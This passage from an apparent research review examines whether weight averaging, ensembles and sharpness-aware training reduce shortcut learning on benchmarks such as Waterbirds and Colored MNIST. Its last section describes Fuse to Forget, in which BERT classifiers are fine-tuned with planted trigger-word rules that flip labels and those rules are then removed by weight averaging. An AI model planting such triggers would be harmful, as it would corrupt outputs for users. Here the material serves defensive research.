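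The model also has only one shortcut, which LaBonte and Muthukumar list among its limitations. Photographs contain many cues, and if separate runs relied on different misleading ones, their errors would differ and averaging could cancel some of the error.

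## Theory and measurement of flatness, group by group

Ramé and colleagues attribute the gains from weight averaging to the cancelling of disagreements between networks, whereas Cha and colleagues attribute them to flatness. If flatness were the cause, it might also help against shortcuts, and SAM would be the obvious method to try. The theory gives little reason to expect this, because it treats flatness and distribution shift separately and covers only the average loss.

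### The bound behind SWAD

Suppose there are $m$ training images from $I$ domains $D_1,\dots,D_I$, and the test images come from another domain $T$. Let $\hat L(\theta)$ be the average training loss, and let

$$\hat L^{\rho}(\theta)=\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\hat L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

be the highest value it reaches within distance $\rho$ of $\theta$. This is the quantity SAM tries to minimize. At a flat minimum it is barely higher than $\hat L(\theta)$. Cha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss $L_T$ on the test domain satisfies

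$$L_T(\theta)<\hat L^{\rho}(\theta)+\frac1{2I}\sum_{i=1}^I\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)+\max_{k}\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The divergence $\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)=2\sup_A|P_{D_i}(A)-P_T(A)|$ is twice the largest difference between the two domains' probabilities for any set of images $A$. The square root is a complexity term. It depends on $N$, the number of regions of width about $\rho$ needed to cover the parameter space, and on $v_k$, the VC dimension of region $k$, which measures how varied the region's classifiers are.

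The proof has two steps. The first shows that moving from the training domains to the test domain raises the expected loss by at most half the average divergence, because the loss lies between 0 and 1 and all domains share one labelling rule. This step does not involve flatness. The second bounds the expected loss on the training distribution by $\hat L^{\rho}$ plus the complexity term.

Flatness and divergence are therefore separate terms in the bound. A flatter solution lowers the bound by the same amount however much the test images differ from the training images, without changing the divergence. Ramé and colleagues raise this as an objection to explaining weight averaging by flatness. In their own decomposition, variance grows as test images differ more from the training images, so averaging can remove more error.

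The bound is also far too loose to predict an error rate. A ResNet-50, the network in these experiments, has about 23 million parameters, and PACS has 9,991 images. Even if the whole parameter space were only twice as wide as $\rho$, the term $\ln N$ would be about 16 million and the square root about 40, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity term also grows without limit as $\rho$ shrinks to zero, when it should approach its value for ordinary training. They attribute this to a loose step in the proof rather than to the idea of seeking flat minima.

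### Applying the bound to Waterbirds

Waterbirds satisfies the assumption of a single labelling rule, apart from a few mislabeled images. This calculation uses the error rate as the loss and assumes that images within each group have the same distribution in training and testing. Minority images make up 5% of the training set and 50% of the test set. No other set of images has a larger difference in probability between training and testing, so half the divergence is 0.45.

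A classifier that uses only the background has an error rate of 5% in training and 50% in testing, and the divergence term allows exactly this difference of 45 percentage points. Such a classifier can also be perfectly flat. If its outputs are far from the decision threshold on every picture, a small change to its parameters changes none of its decisions, so its training error under perturbation stays at 5% and flatness cannot rule it out.

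The bound is weaker still for a single small group. If the test set held only waterbirds on land, which are 1.2% of the training images, half the divergence would be 0.988, and the bound would allow an error rate of nearly 100%. The perturbed training loss also gives little information about this group, because it is an average over all images.

One could instead apply the theorem to waterbirds on land alone, as both the training and the test domain. The divergence would vanish, and the first term would be the perturbed loss of that group. But $m$ would fall from 4,795 to 56, making the part of the complexity term that depends on $N$ about nine times as large. The theory thus gives some reason to seek flatness for each group separately, with a weaker guarantee for smaller groups, but none to expect that flatness of the average loss will protect a minority.

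Cha and colleagues ran one experiment close to this problem, the background challenge, which tests ImageNet classifiers on objects with misleading backgrounds. Averaging helped a little, raising the score from 8.7% with ERM to 10.9% with stochastic weight averaging and 11.8% with SWAD, but the SWAD network still failed about 88% of the time.

### SAM and averaging on DomainBed

If flatness explained the success of weight averaging, other ways of reaching flat minima should succeed as well. Checking this requires a measure of flatness. At a minimum, where the gradient is zero, a small change $\epsilon$ in the parameters gives

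$$L(\theta+\epsilon)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^{\top}H\epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. The worst change of length $\rho$ raises the loss by $\frac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}(H)$, with $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue. A change in a random direction raises it on average by $\frac{\rho^2}{2d}\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and the trace is the sum of all eigenvalues. A network can have a small trace and still be sharp in a few directions.

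Published measurements disagree on whether weight averaging finds flatter minima than SAM. Cha and colleagues perturbed networks trained on PACS in 100 random directions and found SWAD flatter than SAM in every case. Ramé and colleagues computed Hessian traces on OfficeHome and found SAM at least about as flat as a running average of the weights, both on the training domains and on the unseen art domain. For small perturbations these two measures should rank networks the same way, so the disagreement probably comes from the datasets, the averaging methods or the size of the perturbations. Greater flatness could therefore explain why SWAD beats SAM on PACS, but not why the running average was more accurate than SAM on OfficeHome, where it wasn't clearly flatter.

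Combining the methods gives a better test. Cha and colleagues report these accuracies on unseen domains:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| SAM | 85.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 64.5% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| SWAD with SAM | 87.1% | 78.5% | 69.9% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 65.5% |

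Adding SAM to SWAD lowered the average by 1.4 points. Two thirds of that loss comes from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs on which SAM alone did worse than ERM. Cha and colleagues used SAM's default settings in the combination, so tuning them might have narrowed the gap.

Comparing against the ERM row overstates both methods' gains. When Cha and colleagues reran ERM with three times as many training steps on DomainNet, its average rose to 64.2%, which leaves SWAD ahead by 2.7 points and SAM by only 0.3. In a separate comparison on PACS, SAM raised accuracy on familiar domains from 96.6% to 97.4%, but its gain on the unseen domain, from 85.3% to 85.5%, was within the noise.

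Ramé and colleagues found the same pattern on the art domain of OfficeHome. Combining SAM with a running average produced flatter networks than either method alone, but they were no more accurate than those from the running average alone. With DiWA, SAM slightly improved the individual networks, from 62.9% to 63.5%, but lowered the accuracy of a 20-network average from 67.3% to 66.7%. Ramé and colleagues also found that copies from one SAM run make more similar errors than copies from an ordinary run. Cha and colleagues had guessed much the same explanation, that SAM leaves less variety among the weights, so averaging them brings less benefit.

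These results suggest that flatness alone does not explain the gains from averaging, and they fit the variance account well. However, they all concern diversity shift and accuracy over a whole test domain, so they don't establish whether flatness would help a minority group.

### How an average can hide a sharp minority

Let $L_g$ be the average loss of group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ its share of the training data. The overall loss is the weighted sum $L=\sum_g\alpha_gL_g$. Differentiating twice gives the same relation for the Hessians:

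$$H=\sum_g\alpha_gH_g.$$

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1,000 in some direction for waterbirds on land and zero for every other group. The average loss then has a curvature of only about 12 in that direction. A small step in that direction would hardly change the average loss but could change many decisions about waterbirds on land. If no group has negative curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for waterbirds on land can be up to 86 times that of the Hessian for the average loss.

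SAM inherits this weighting. To first order, its objective is

$$L(\theta)+\rho\,\Big\|\sum_g\alpha_g\nabla L_g(\theta)\Big\|,$$

and the gradients of different groups can cancel inside the norm. With a minority share of 5%, the minority's loss can slope 19 times as steeply as the majority's in the opposite direction, and the penalty will still be zero. Once a network has fitted all its training images, every group's gradient is close to zero and only the curvature matters. The minority's curvature then counts for 5% of the total.

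*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* proposes a remedy called ASGDRO, which combines group DRO with a sharpness-aware step. To first order its objective is

$$\max_g\big[L_g(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla L_g(\theta)\|\big],$$

in which group shares no longer appear. This version needs a separate perturbation for each group. In all experiments except a toy example, the researchers instead computed one perturbation from the average loss and applied it to every group, which takes less computation. An earlier version of *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* gives a further reason. SAM's estimate of sharpness depends on the size of the loss, which can differ greatly between groups, so separate perturbations could distort the weights that group DRO assigns. But in the shared version the average loss again determines the direction of the perturbation, and that need not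 be the direction in which the minority is sharpest.

### Hessian eigenvalues by group

A table in the supplement to *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* lists the largest Hessian eigenvalue on Waterbirds for the majority groups, the minority groups and the total. The table includes ASAM, a variant of SAM that adjusts its perturbation to the scale of the weights.

| Training method | Majority | Minority | Minority ÷ majority | Total |
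|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 990 | 4,894 | 4.9 | 2,265 |
| ASAM | 972 | 5,475 | 5.6 | 2,624 |
| Group DRO | 131 | 447 | 3.4 | 353 |
| ASGDRO | 107 | 342 | 3.2 | 279 |

The ERM network is about five times as sharp for the minority as for the majority, which the weighted sum of Hessians allows. ASAM's largest eigenvalue was 2% lower than ERM's for the majority and 12% higher for the minority. Since ASAM did not flatten the minority loss, it does not test whether doing so would help. Its worst-group accuracy was still higher than the ERM figure in the same paper, so minority flatness, at least by this measure, does not explain that improvement.

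The eigenvalues may also miss some of what ASAM does. If a network's neurons replace negative inputs with zero, as is usual, multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged. But the curvature with respect to the divided weights becomes 100 times as large. ASAM corrects for such changes of scale, while ordinary Hessian eigenvalues do not. Comparisons between groups within one network are safer than comparisons between networks, because the groups share the same parameters.

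The most striking difference in the table is between ERM and Group DRO, whose minority eigenvalue is 91% lower even though it has no sharpness term. The sharpness-aware step in ASGDRO lowers it by a further 23%. Perhaps a network that classifies the minority by the bird has a flatter loss there, in which case flatness would be a result of learning the core feature and not a cause. The penalty on large weights could also contribute, because the search covered a wide range of penalty strengths and a stronger penalty changes the scale of the weights. The table gives a single value per entry, with no spread across training runs.

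It is also unclear which images the researchers used. Neither the paper nor its supplement states whether the Hessians come from training, validation or test data, but the numbers themselves rule out some possibilities. The largest eigenvalue of a weighted average of matrices cannot exceed the weighted average of their largest eigenvalues. If the columns covered the training set in its natural proportions, ERM's total could therefore be at most

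$$0.95\times990+0.05\times4894\approx1185,$$

and the table gives 2,265. Half of the validation and test images come from minority groups. That would fit the rows for ERM and ASAM, but it would limit group DRO's total to 289, below the reported 353. The group DRO figure requires a minority share of at least 70%, and the ASGDRO figure at least 73%. The "total" may rest on a different sample, or the other two columns may not cover all four groups.

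The result's meaning depends on the missing detail of whether curvature was measured on training or test images. On training images, high curvature for the minority suggests that the network has memorized those images in a fragile way. On test images, the network misclassifies many minority images, so it is not at a minimum of their loss, and the high curvature could simply accompany the high loss.

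For CelebA, *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* compares only group DRO and ASGDRO. Under group DRO the loss was sharpest for blond women and blond men, and under ASGDRO the eigenvalues were more even across groups. Both groups belong to the rarer class, so the sharpness may have as much to do with class imbalance as with the shortcut. The comparison omits ERM and ASAM, so it does not show whether seeking flatness alone would have made the eigenvalues more even across groups.

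### Large learning rates

Some results give more support to the idea that training toward flat minima reduces shortcut use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that networks trained with larger learning rates rely less on shortcuts. Large learning rates also tend to produce flatter minima. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last and the network moves away from the minimum. The curvature limit is therefore 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 20 at a rate of 0.1. Real networks follow this rule approximately.

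The researchers built datasets in which a simple feature matches the label in 90% to 97.5% of training images but carries no information about it at test time. In MNIST-CIFAR, for example, each image joins a photograph of an object, which defines the label, to a handwritten digit that usually matches that label. Double MNIST pairs two digits, and the brighter one is the shortcut. Their Colored MNIST has ten classes and no deliberately flipped labels, unlike the version on which DiWA failed. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy of a ResNet-18 as they varied the learning rate or the radius of ASAM's perturbation.

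| Dataset | Varying the learning rate | Varying ASAM's radius |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.3% to 92.2% | 68.7% to 91.0% |
| Double MNIST | 88.1% to 96.4% | 85.7% to 95.8% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 24.3% to 47.5% | 26.3% to 34.1% |

ASAM did nearly as well as a large learning rate on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, but much worse on MNIST-CIFAR. The first two results are evidence that sharpness-aware training can reduce reliance on a shortcut. They do not establish that flatness is the reason, because SAM can also change which features a network learns. The results are also the best from a wide range of settings, and they report average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy.

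Varying the learning rate had a much smaller effect on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. Barsbey and colleagues describe hair color as the spurious feature and gender as the core one, the reverse of the usual task. Unless this is a mistake, the figures are not comparable with other CelebA results.

They do not credit flatness for the improvement. In their explanation, networks learn the shortcut first at any learning rate, which leaves them right on most images and wrong on the exceptions. A large learning rate then makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in both its correct and its incorrect answers. Let $k$ be the factor by which the outputs grow, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the original margins, in the network's raw outputs, by which it is right on ordinary images and wrong on exceptions. For large $k$, the standard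 cross-entropy loss behaves as

$$\text{loss on an exception}\approx k\beta,\qquad\text{loss on an ordinary image}\approx e^{-k\alpha}.$$

If both margins are 2 and exceptions make up 5% of a batch, the exceptions supply 47% of the loss at $k=1$ and 99% at $k=3$. They then dominate the updates, much as if they had been given extra weight, and the network has to learn something better than the shortcut. With a small learning rate, the network can keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions.

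This argument does not involve curvature. Barsbey and colleagues support it by showing that test accuracy correlates strongly with the largest share of the batch loss that came from exceptions at any point in training. On flatness, they report only "initial evidence" that the wide minima found with large learning rates go together with greater use of core features, and they leave the connection to future work. They also acknowledge that they lack a complete explanation of how optimization, the loss surface and learned features fit together.

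On Colored MNIST, continuing to train after the network had classified every training image correctly changed test accuracy very little, at either a low or a high learning rate. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations gave more encouraging results, but their networks could not memorize exceptions.

The result also complicates tests of stochastic weight averaging. If a network trained this way relied less on a shortcut than an ERM network, the cause could be the high learning rate rather than the averaging. Timing may matter as well. On CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues started with a rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001 at different points, and found that the first 1,000 steps provided nearly all the benefit of the high rate. Stochastic weight averaging uses its high rate late in training, when the network's features may already be fixed. Separating the effect of averaging from that of the learning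 rate would require comparing averaged and unaveraged networks trained on the same learning-rate schedule.

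## Experiments in which every model learns the same planted shortcut

It is hard to tell which cue a network relies on in ordinary photographs, so some researchers plant a shortcut in the training images. They can then work out in advance how a network that uses only that shortcut would score, and compare trained networks' scores with that. Averaging should fail if every training run learns the planted shortcut, but may help if only some runs do.

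### A colour that reverses at test time

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built Colored MNIST from handwritten digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour matches the resulting label in 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in a second and only 10% in a third. If a network trains on the first two domains, the link between colour and label is reversed when it is tested on the third.

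Shape points to the correct label 75% of the time, and colour does so in 85% of the pooled training images. Shape and colour are independent once the label is fixed, so colour is the better guess whenever they conflict. The most accurate rule on the training data is therefore to follow colour and ignore the digit. This rule is right on 85% of the training images but 10% of the images in the reversed domain. A model that identified every shape correctly and ignored colour would score 75% in both.

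The ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the reversed domain. Its training accuracy is above 85%, so it must have memorized some of the exceptions. The same kind of network trained on grey digits scored 73.0% in the reversed domain, so it could learn the shapes when colour was unavailable.

Ramé and colleagues used Colored MNIST to check their prediction that averaging fails under correlation shift. They trained 20 small convolutional networks with different settings, following the DomainBed procedure. The table shows accuracy in the reversed domain under two rules for choosing among trained networks.

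| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Running average of one run | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Ensemble of 20 networks | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| DiWA, all 20 networks | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| DiWA, all 60 networks | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| DiWA, selected networks only | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 58.5% |

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the dataset to test invariant risk minimization (IRM). The IRM figures, unlike the others, come from earlier DomainBed runs.

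Every figure in the middle column is within 0.6 points of the 10% that the colour rule predicts. The single networks, the ensemble and the weight averages all behave as if they use only colour, so averaging cancels almost none of the error.

The average over all three domains hides this failure. When the reversed domain is one of the two training domains, colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so it is little help in predicting the label. ERM then scores 71.5% and 73.3% on the remaining domains, close to the ceiling of 75%. Averaging did not help there either. The ensemble scored 71.0% and 72.9%, and the 20-network DiWA average scored 69.1% and 72.6%. DiWA's larger drop may have a separate cause, since these small networks did not start from pretrained weights, which would have kept their weights close together.

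### Why ERM's score doubles when the selection rule changes

The training was the same in both columns and only the choice among the finished networks differed, so ERM's rise from 10.3% to 21.5% doesn't show that ordinary training resists the shortcut better than an ensemble does.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, describes both rules. Under training-domain selection, the researcher sets aside a fifth of each training domain, pools these images and keeps the network with the highest accuracy on them. In Colored MNIST, the validation images carry the same link between colour and label as the training images. A network that relies on colour scores about 85% on them, while the best possible network that relies on shape scores only 75%, so the rule selects the colour network. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*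 (2022) reports the same problem: some checkpoints did well in validation and badly at test.

Under test-domain selection, the researcher keeps the network that does best on held-out images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit each method to 20 candidates, so ERM's 21.5% is the score of the best of 20 networks, chosen using labels from the reversed domain. They do not consider test-domain selection a valid way to compare methods, because a real user would not have those labels. They include it to show what a method could achieve if someone solved the selection problem.

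The ensemble and the full DiWA averages use every network, so their scores are the same under both selection rules. ERM's 21.5% therefore comes from one selected network, while the 9.9% comes from 20 networks without selection. The version of DiWA that adds a network only if doing so improves validation accuracy matched ERM's 21.5%, probably because it kept the best network and rejected the rest.

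The higher figure means that at least one of the 20 networks relied on colour slightly less than the others. In the ensemble, the majority outweighed that network, as in the earlier voting example.

IRM gains far more from test-domain selection because it is trained to find features on which one final classifier is the best choice in every training domain at once. Colour does not meet this requirement, because the best classifier would rely on it more in the 90% domain than in the 80% domain, whereas shape is right 75% of the time in both. In the original experiment, IRM had lower training accuracy than ERM (70.8% against 87.4%) but reached 66.9% in the reversed domain. *Fishr* (2021), which matches the variance of the gradients across domains, did about as well as IRM in the DomainBed comparison, at 58.9% with test-domain selection and 10.1% without it. These methods can produce networks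 that classify by shape, but finding those networks required labels from the domain where the shortcut fails.

### Shortcuts that are easier to learn, but no more accurate

Colored MNIST is an extreme case, because colour predicts its training labels better than shape does. On Waterbirds, the bird is a more reliable cue than the background. Even so, experiments with equally accurate cues give little reason to expect that some runs will rely on the bird and others on the background if one cue is much easier to learn.

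In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) made collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object such as a vehicle or an animal. In the training collages, any one of the four pictures is enough to predict the label. To find out which picture a network uses, they kept one informative and randomized the other three.

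Each score below is the best from 32 small networks trained from different random seeds. When the digit predicted the label, the score was 99.7%. When only the house number, the clothing or the object did, the scores were 50.0%, 51.2% and 50.1% respectively, about the 50% expected from guessing. The same kind of network reached 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7% on these pictures when nothing else in the training data predicted the label. Five repetitions gave the same result. An ensemble of these networks would have combined 32 predictions based only on the digit. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) cites an earlier finding that varying the architecture as well as the initial weights did not help against strong shortcuts.

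Networks may even rely on a cue that is easier to learn but *less* accurate. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which each input is a list of 50 numbers. The sign of one number gives the label in half of the inputs. In the other half, this number is close to zero and carries no information, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 75% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers predicts the label perfectly, but its values alternate between the classes in seven bands, a pattern that is harder to learn.

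Every network relied on the easy number alone and misclassified the same inputs, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. Relying on the same imperfect cue was enough to cause this failure, even though the training and test data came from the same distribution.

Shah and colleagues then removed the easy number and gave all 50 numbers equally difficult patterns of five bands. Networks with different random starting weights now relied on different numbers. Individual networks again scored about 75%, this time because they overfitted a small training set. Combining networks had made no difference when they all relied on the same number, but now an ensemble of five improved accuracy by roughly 15% and an ensemble of ten by roughly 20%.

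### Digits on photographic backgrounds

A network may also learn a shortcut in some runs but not others. In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* at Delft University of Technology, Hidayat (2026) varies the difficulty of a shortcut to find out when this happens.

Each image shows the black silhouette of a handwritten digit on a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Each of the ten digits has its own set of $N$ background photographs, with no overlap between sets, so in training either the digit or the background is enough to determine the label. The photographs in a set have nothing in common, so a network can use the background as a shortcut only by memorizing which photographs go with which digit. It must memorize ten photographs when $N=1$ and 640 when $N=64$. Increasing $N$ makes the shortcut harder to learn but no less reliable.

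Hidayat used two main tests. One keeps the training backgrounds but reshuffles them among the digits, so that a memorized background suggests the wrong answer. The other uses photographs that never occurred in training, which removes the shortcut but also makes the images unfamiliar. For the reshuffled test he also measured the background-follow rate,

$$\text{follow rate}=P(\hat y=y_{\text{bg}}),$$

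where $\hat y$ is the predicted digit and $y_{\text{bg}}$ is the digit whose set supplied the background.

The main experiments used LeNet, a convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters, trained with squared error. Each result is the average of 20 runs, with four sets of random seeds for each of five versions of the dataset. When Hidayat removed the backgrounds, a single network recognised about 94% of the digits.

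| Test | Backgrounds per digit ($N$) | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled backgrounds | 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| Reshuffled backgrounds | 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| New backgrounds | 4 | 45.7% | 67.6% |

With fewer than four backgrounds per digit, networks followed the background almost every time, and averaging did not change this. With 32 or more, a single network scored above 91% on the reshuffled test, so an ensemble had little left to correct. The large gain came in between and was 17.1 points at $N=8$ (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8), mostly from adding one more network.

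At $N=8$, the follow rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight. This improvement is larger than it seems, because even a network that ignored backgrounds would have a follow rate above zero. The ensemble's accuracy and follow rate add up to 104.7%, so some test images must have kept a background from their own digit's set. For those images, a correct answer also counts as following the background. A fully random reshuffle would leave about 10% of the images in this position, so a network that ignored backgrounds would have a follow rate of about 10%.

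Hidayat computed the follow rate from the averaged prediction, and he notes that this rate alone does not show whether the members rely less on the background or their errors cancel. The design suggests cancellation, because all eight networks were trained independently with the same recipe, so there is no reason for ensemble members to rely less on backgrounds than a network trained alone.

Cancellation requires the networks to disagree, and another of his checks suggests where they did. He drew random subsets of two and four networks from each ensemble and compared their accuracies. The choice of subset mattered most at intermediate values of $N$, where the gain from averaging was also largest. The runs all follow the background when the shortcut is easy and the digit when it is hard. In between, they differ in how much they have memorized, and the average favours the digit if enough of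 them have learned to recognize it.

At $N=4$, a single network did only 8.2 points better on new backgrounds than on reshuffled ones, but eight networks did 25.5 points better. This is probably because a reshuffled background pushes all the networks toward the same wrong digit, whereas a new background suggests no particular digit, so their errors scatter. This resembles the difference between correlation shift and diversity shift in the theory. Hidayat is more cautious because new backgrounds change two things at once, and he bases his conclusions about shortcuts mainly on the reshuffled test.

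### How far the gain at eight backgrounds extends

The gain depends heavily on the training loss. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the largest improvement on the reshuffled test was 5.3 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 9.9), at $N=16$. At $N=8$, where squared error gave the 17-point gain, the reported differences between the losses imply that a single cross-entropy network scored about 38% and an ensemble of eight about 37%. The thesis does not explain why squared error did so much better. The learning rate may have contributed, since the listed rate of 1.0 is unusually high and the two losses produce updates of different sizes.

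One larger network can also be more accurate than two averaged smaller ones with about the same total number of parameters. Hidayat compared two averaged copies of a wide residual network, with 349,000 parameters in total, to one deeper network of the same family with 369,000. At $N=16$, the deeper network was 25.4 points more accurate than the averaged pair on the reshuffled test, with a confidence interval from 7.4 to 42.5. Averaging the two smaller networks gained only 2.5 points over using one of them, which is within the noise.

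Larger networks do not always resist shortcuts better, however. At $N=8$, the tiny LeNet scored 71.3%, while the smaller residual network scored 13.0% and the deeper one 26.6%. Hidayat suggests that networks with more capacity can memorize more backgrounds, and so keep using the shortcut for longer. The comparison is fragile because some residual networks failed to learn even the ordinary task, and he excluded results below 90% accuracy on it. At $N=16$, this removed 6 of the 20 results for the smaller residual network and 1 of 10 for the deeper one.

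The images are artificial, the networks are small, and the ensembles have at most eight members. Every training background also matches its digit, so, unlike in Waterbirds, no minority images push the network toward the core feature. But water backgrounds look alike, so a network can learn to detect water instead of memorizing hundreds of unrelated photographs. In that respect Waterbirds may be closer to the small values of $N$, where averaging did little, though Hidayat did not test this.

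Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers separately on BAR (biased activity recognition), a dataset of real photographs. Its training images show six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and its test images show them in other places, such as climbing on ice. The classifiers' average accuracy was 62.0%, and their ensemble scored 63.1%. The best of the 64, chosen with test labels, reached only 64.9%. All of them used the same frozen features from a pretrained network and differed only in a small classifier on top, which limited how much they could disagree.

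### What agreement between networks indicates

If averaging helps only where networks disagree, disagreement might also be a sign that they have learned a shortcut. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) examined this with ensembles of three small networks that sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9). In some training sets the colour of the whole image indicated the class, and in others the colour of a single corner pixel did. These cues appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images.

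Their measure of disagreement compares the uncertainty of the averaged prediction with the average uncertainty of the members. Let $p_m$ be the class probabilities from network $m$, $\bar p$ their average over $M$ networks, $K$ the number of classes, and $H$ the entropy, which is zero for a fully confident prediction and $\log K$ for an even spread over all classes. Then

$$\text{disagreement}=\frac{1}{\log K}\left[H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H(p_m)\right].$$

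If three networks each assign all their probability to a different class, their average prediction is spread evenly over those three classes and the measure equals 1. If all three assign it to the same class, the measure equals 0, whether or not that class is correct.

Wimmer and colleagues tested the ensembles on uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from training. On the least confident predictions, networks trained with a strong colour cue were each nearly certain but disagreed with each other almost completely. Networks trained without a cue showed a mixture of individual uncertainty and disagreement. Ensembles of five gave similar results.

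Training on a shortcut can therefore make networks disagree *more*. This differs from the results on Colored MNIST because the test images are different. The uncoloured zeros lack the cue, so networks that rely on colour have no common basis for an answer. In the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, the cue is present and leads every network to the same wrong label. Wimmer and colleagues did not test images with misleading colours, but they acknowledge that networks which learn the same shortcut need not disagree.

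Disagreement did not make the averaged prediction correct either. On digits without the colour cue, accuracy was 97% after training without a shortcut and 95% when half of the training images were coloured. It fell to 67% when 95% of them were coloured and to 41% when all were, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. When networks disagree, averaging works only if the correct answer has the most support, and these networks had learned too little about the digits for that.

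The single-pixel cue produced less disagreement. When every training image contained it, the networks agreed more on the unfamiliar zeros as training went on, which Wimmer and colleagues describe as a sort of model collapse. The ensemble still misclassified about a third of ordinary digits without the pixel, so growing agreement did not mean the networks had stopped using the cue.

*Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (2025) makes the same point about shared errors in general, using an ensemble fitted to simple synthetic data. When all the members had the same systematic error, their disagreement stayed low, so it would not have revealed the error. The error appeared instead as noise in the data, although the data contained almost none.

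## Experiments in which the combined models rely on different cues

Averaging is more likely to remove shortcuts when each network has learned a different one. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained language models to rely on different planted shortcuts, then averaged their weights. The shortcuts almost disappeared, and the averaged model could still do the task. This is the clearest case of averaging removing shortcuts, but the models in ordinary ensembles rarely learn different ones.

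### Language models with a different shortcut each

Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. To plant shortcuts, they inserted artificial words that occur in no real review at random places in about a sixth of the training reviews, and replaced the label of each with one that followed a fixed rule. They kept the labels of the other reviews, but also inserted a stray artificial word into a quarter of them. The table lists the seven rules, where A, B and C stand for the artificial words.

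| Rule | Label it assigns |
|---|---|
| Single token | Negative if the review contains A, positive if it contains B |
| Token in context | The same, but only if the review also contains C |
| Ordered pair | Negative if A comes before B, positive if B comes before A |
| Last token | Negative if A comes last, positive if B comes last |
| OR | Negative if both inserted words are A, otherwise positive |
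| AND | Positive if both inserted words are B, otherwise negative |
| More than | Negative if A occurs more often than B, positive if B occurs more often |

Each model learned one rule, training until it applied that rule correctly in more than 95% of altered validation reviews. The labels of these reviews are unrelated to their sentiment, so a model that ignores the artificial words scores about 50%.

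The average of six such models scored close to 50% on all the rules. On ordinary reviews it was slightly but significantly more accurate than the individual models. A single model trained on the combined data of all six still followed most of the rules.

To test what happens to a shared shortcut, Zaman and colleagues trained two models that both learned the token-in-context rule. One also learned the ordered-pair rule, and the other learned the OR rule. The averaged model kept the shared rule, with a small drop in accuracy, and mostly lost the other two.

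Some of the forgetting in the six-model average must come from rules that contradict each other. The ordered-pair and last-token rules assign opposite labels to any review with one A and one B, and so do OR and AND. Any six of the seven rules include at least one of these opposing pairs. But contradiction doesn't explain all the forgetting, because the token-in-context and ordered-pair rules apply to different reviews, and averaging a model that had one with a model that had the other still removed both rules.

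These results are consistent with the theorem that averaging leaves bias unchanged, because the theorem assumes that all the networks are trained with the same recipe, and here each model has its own training data. On a review that triggers the ordered-pair rule, one model relies on the artificial words while most of the others rely on the sentiment, so the average prediction is mostly right.

However, averaging can weaken useful abilities as well as shortcuts. When Zaman and colleagues averaged a trained model with one that had random weights, accuracy on both the task and the shortcut fell to chance. If only one network in a set had learned to recognise the bird in Waterbirds, averaging could weaken that ability.

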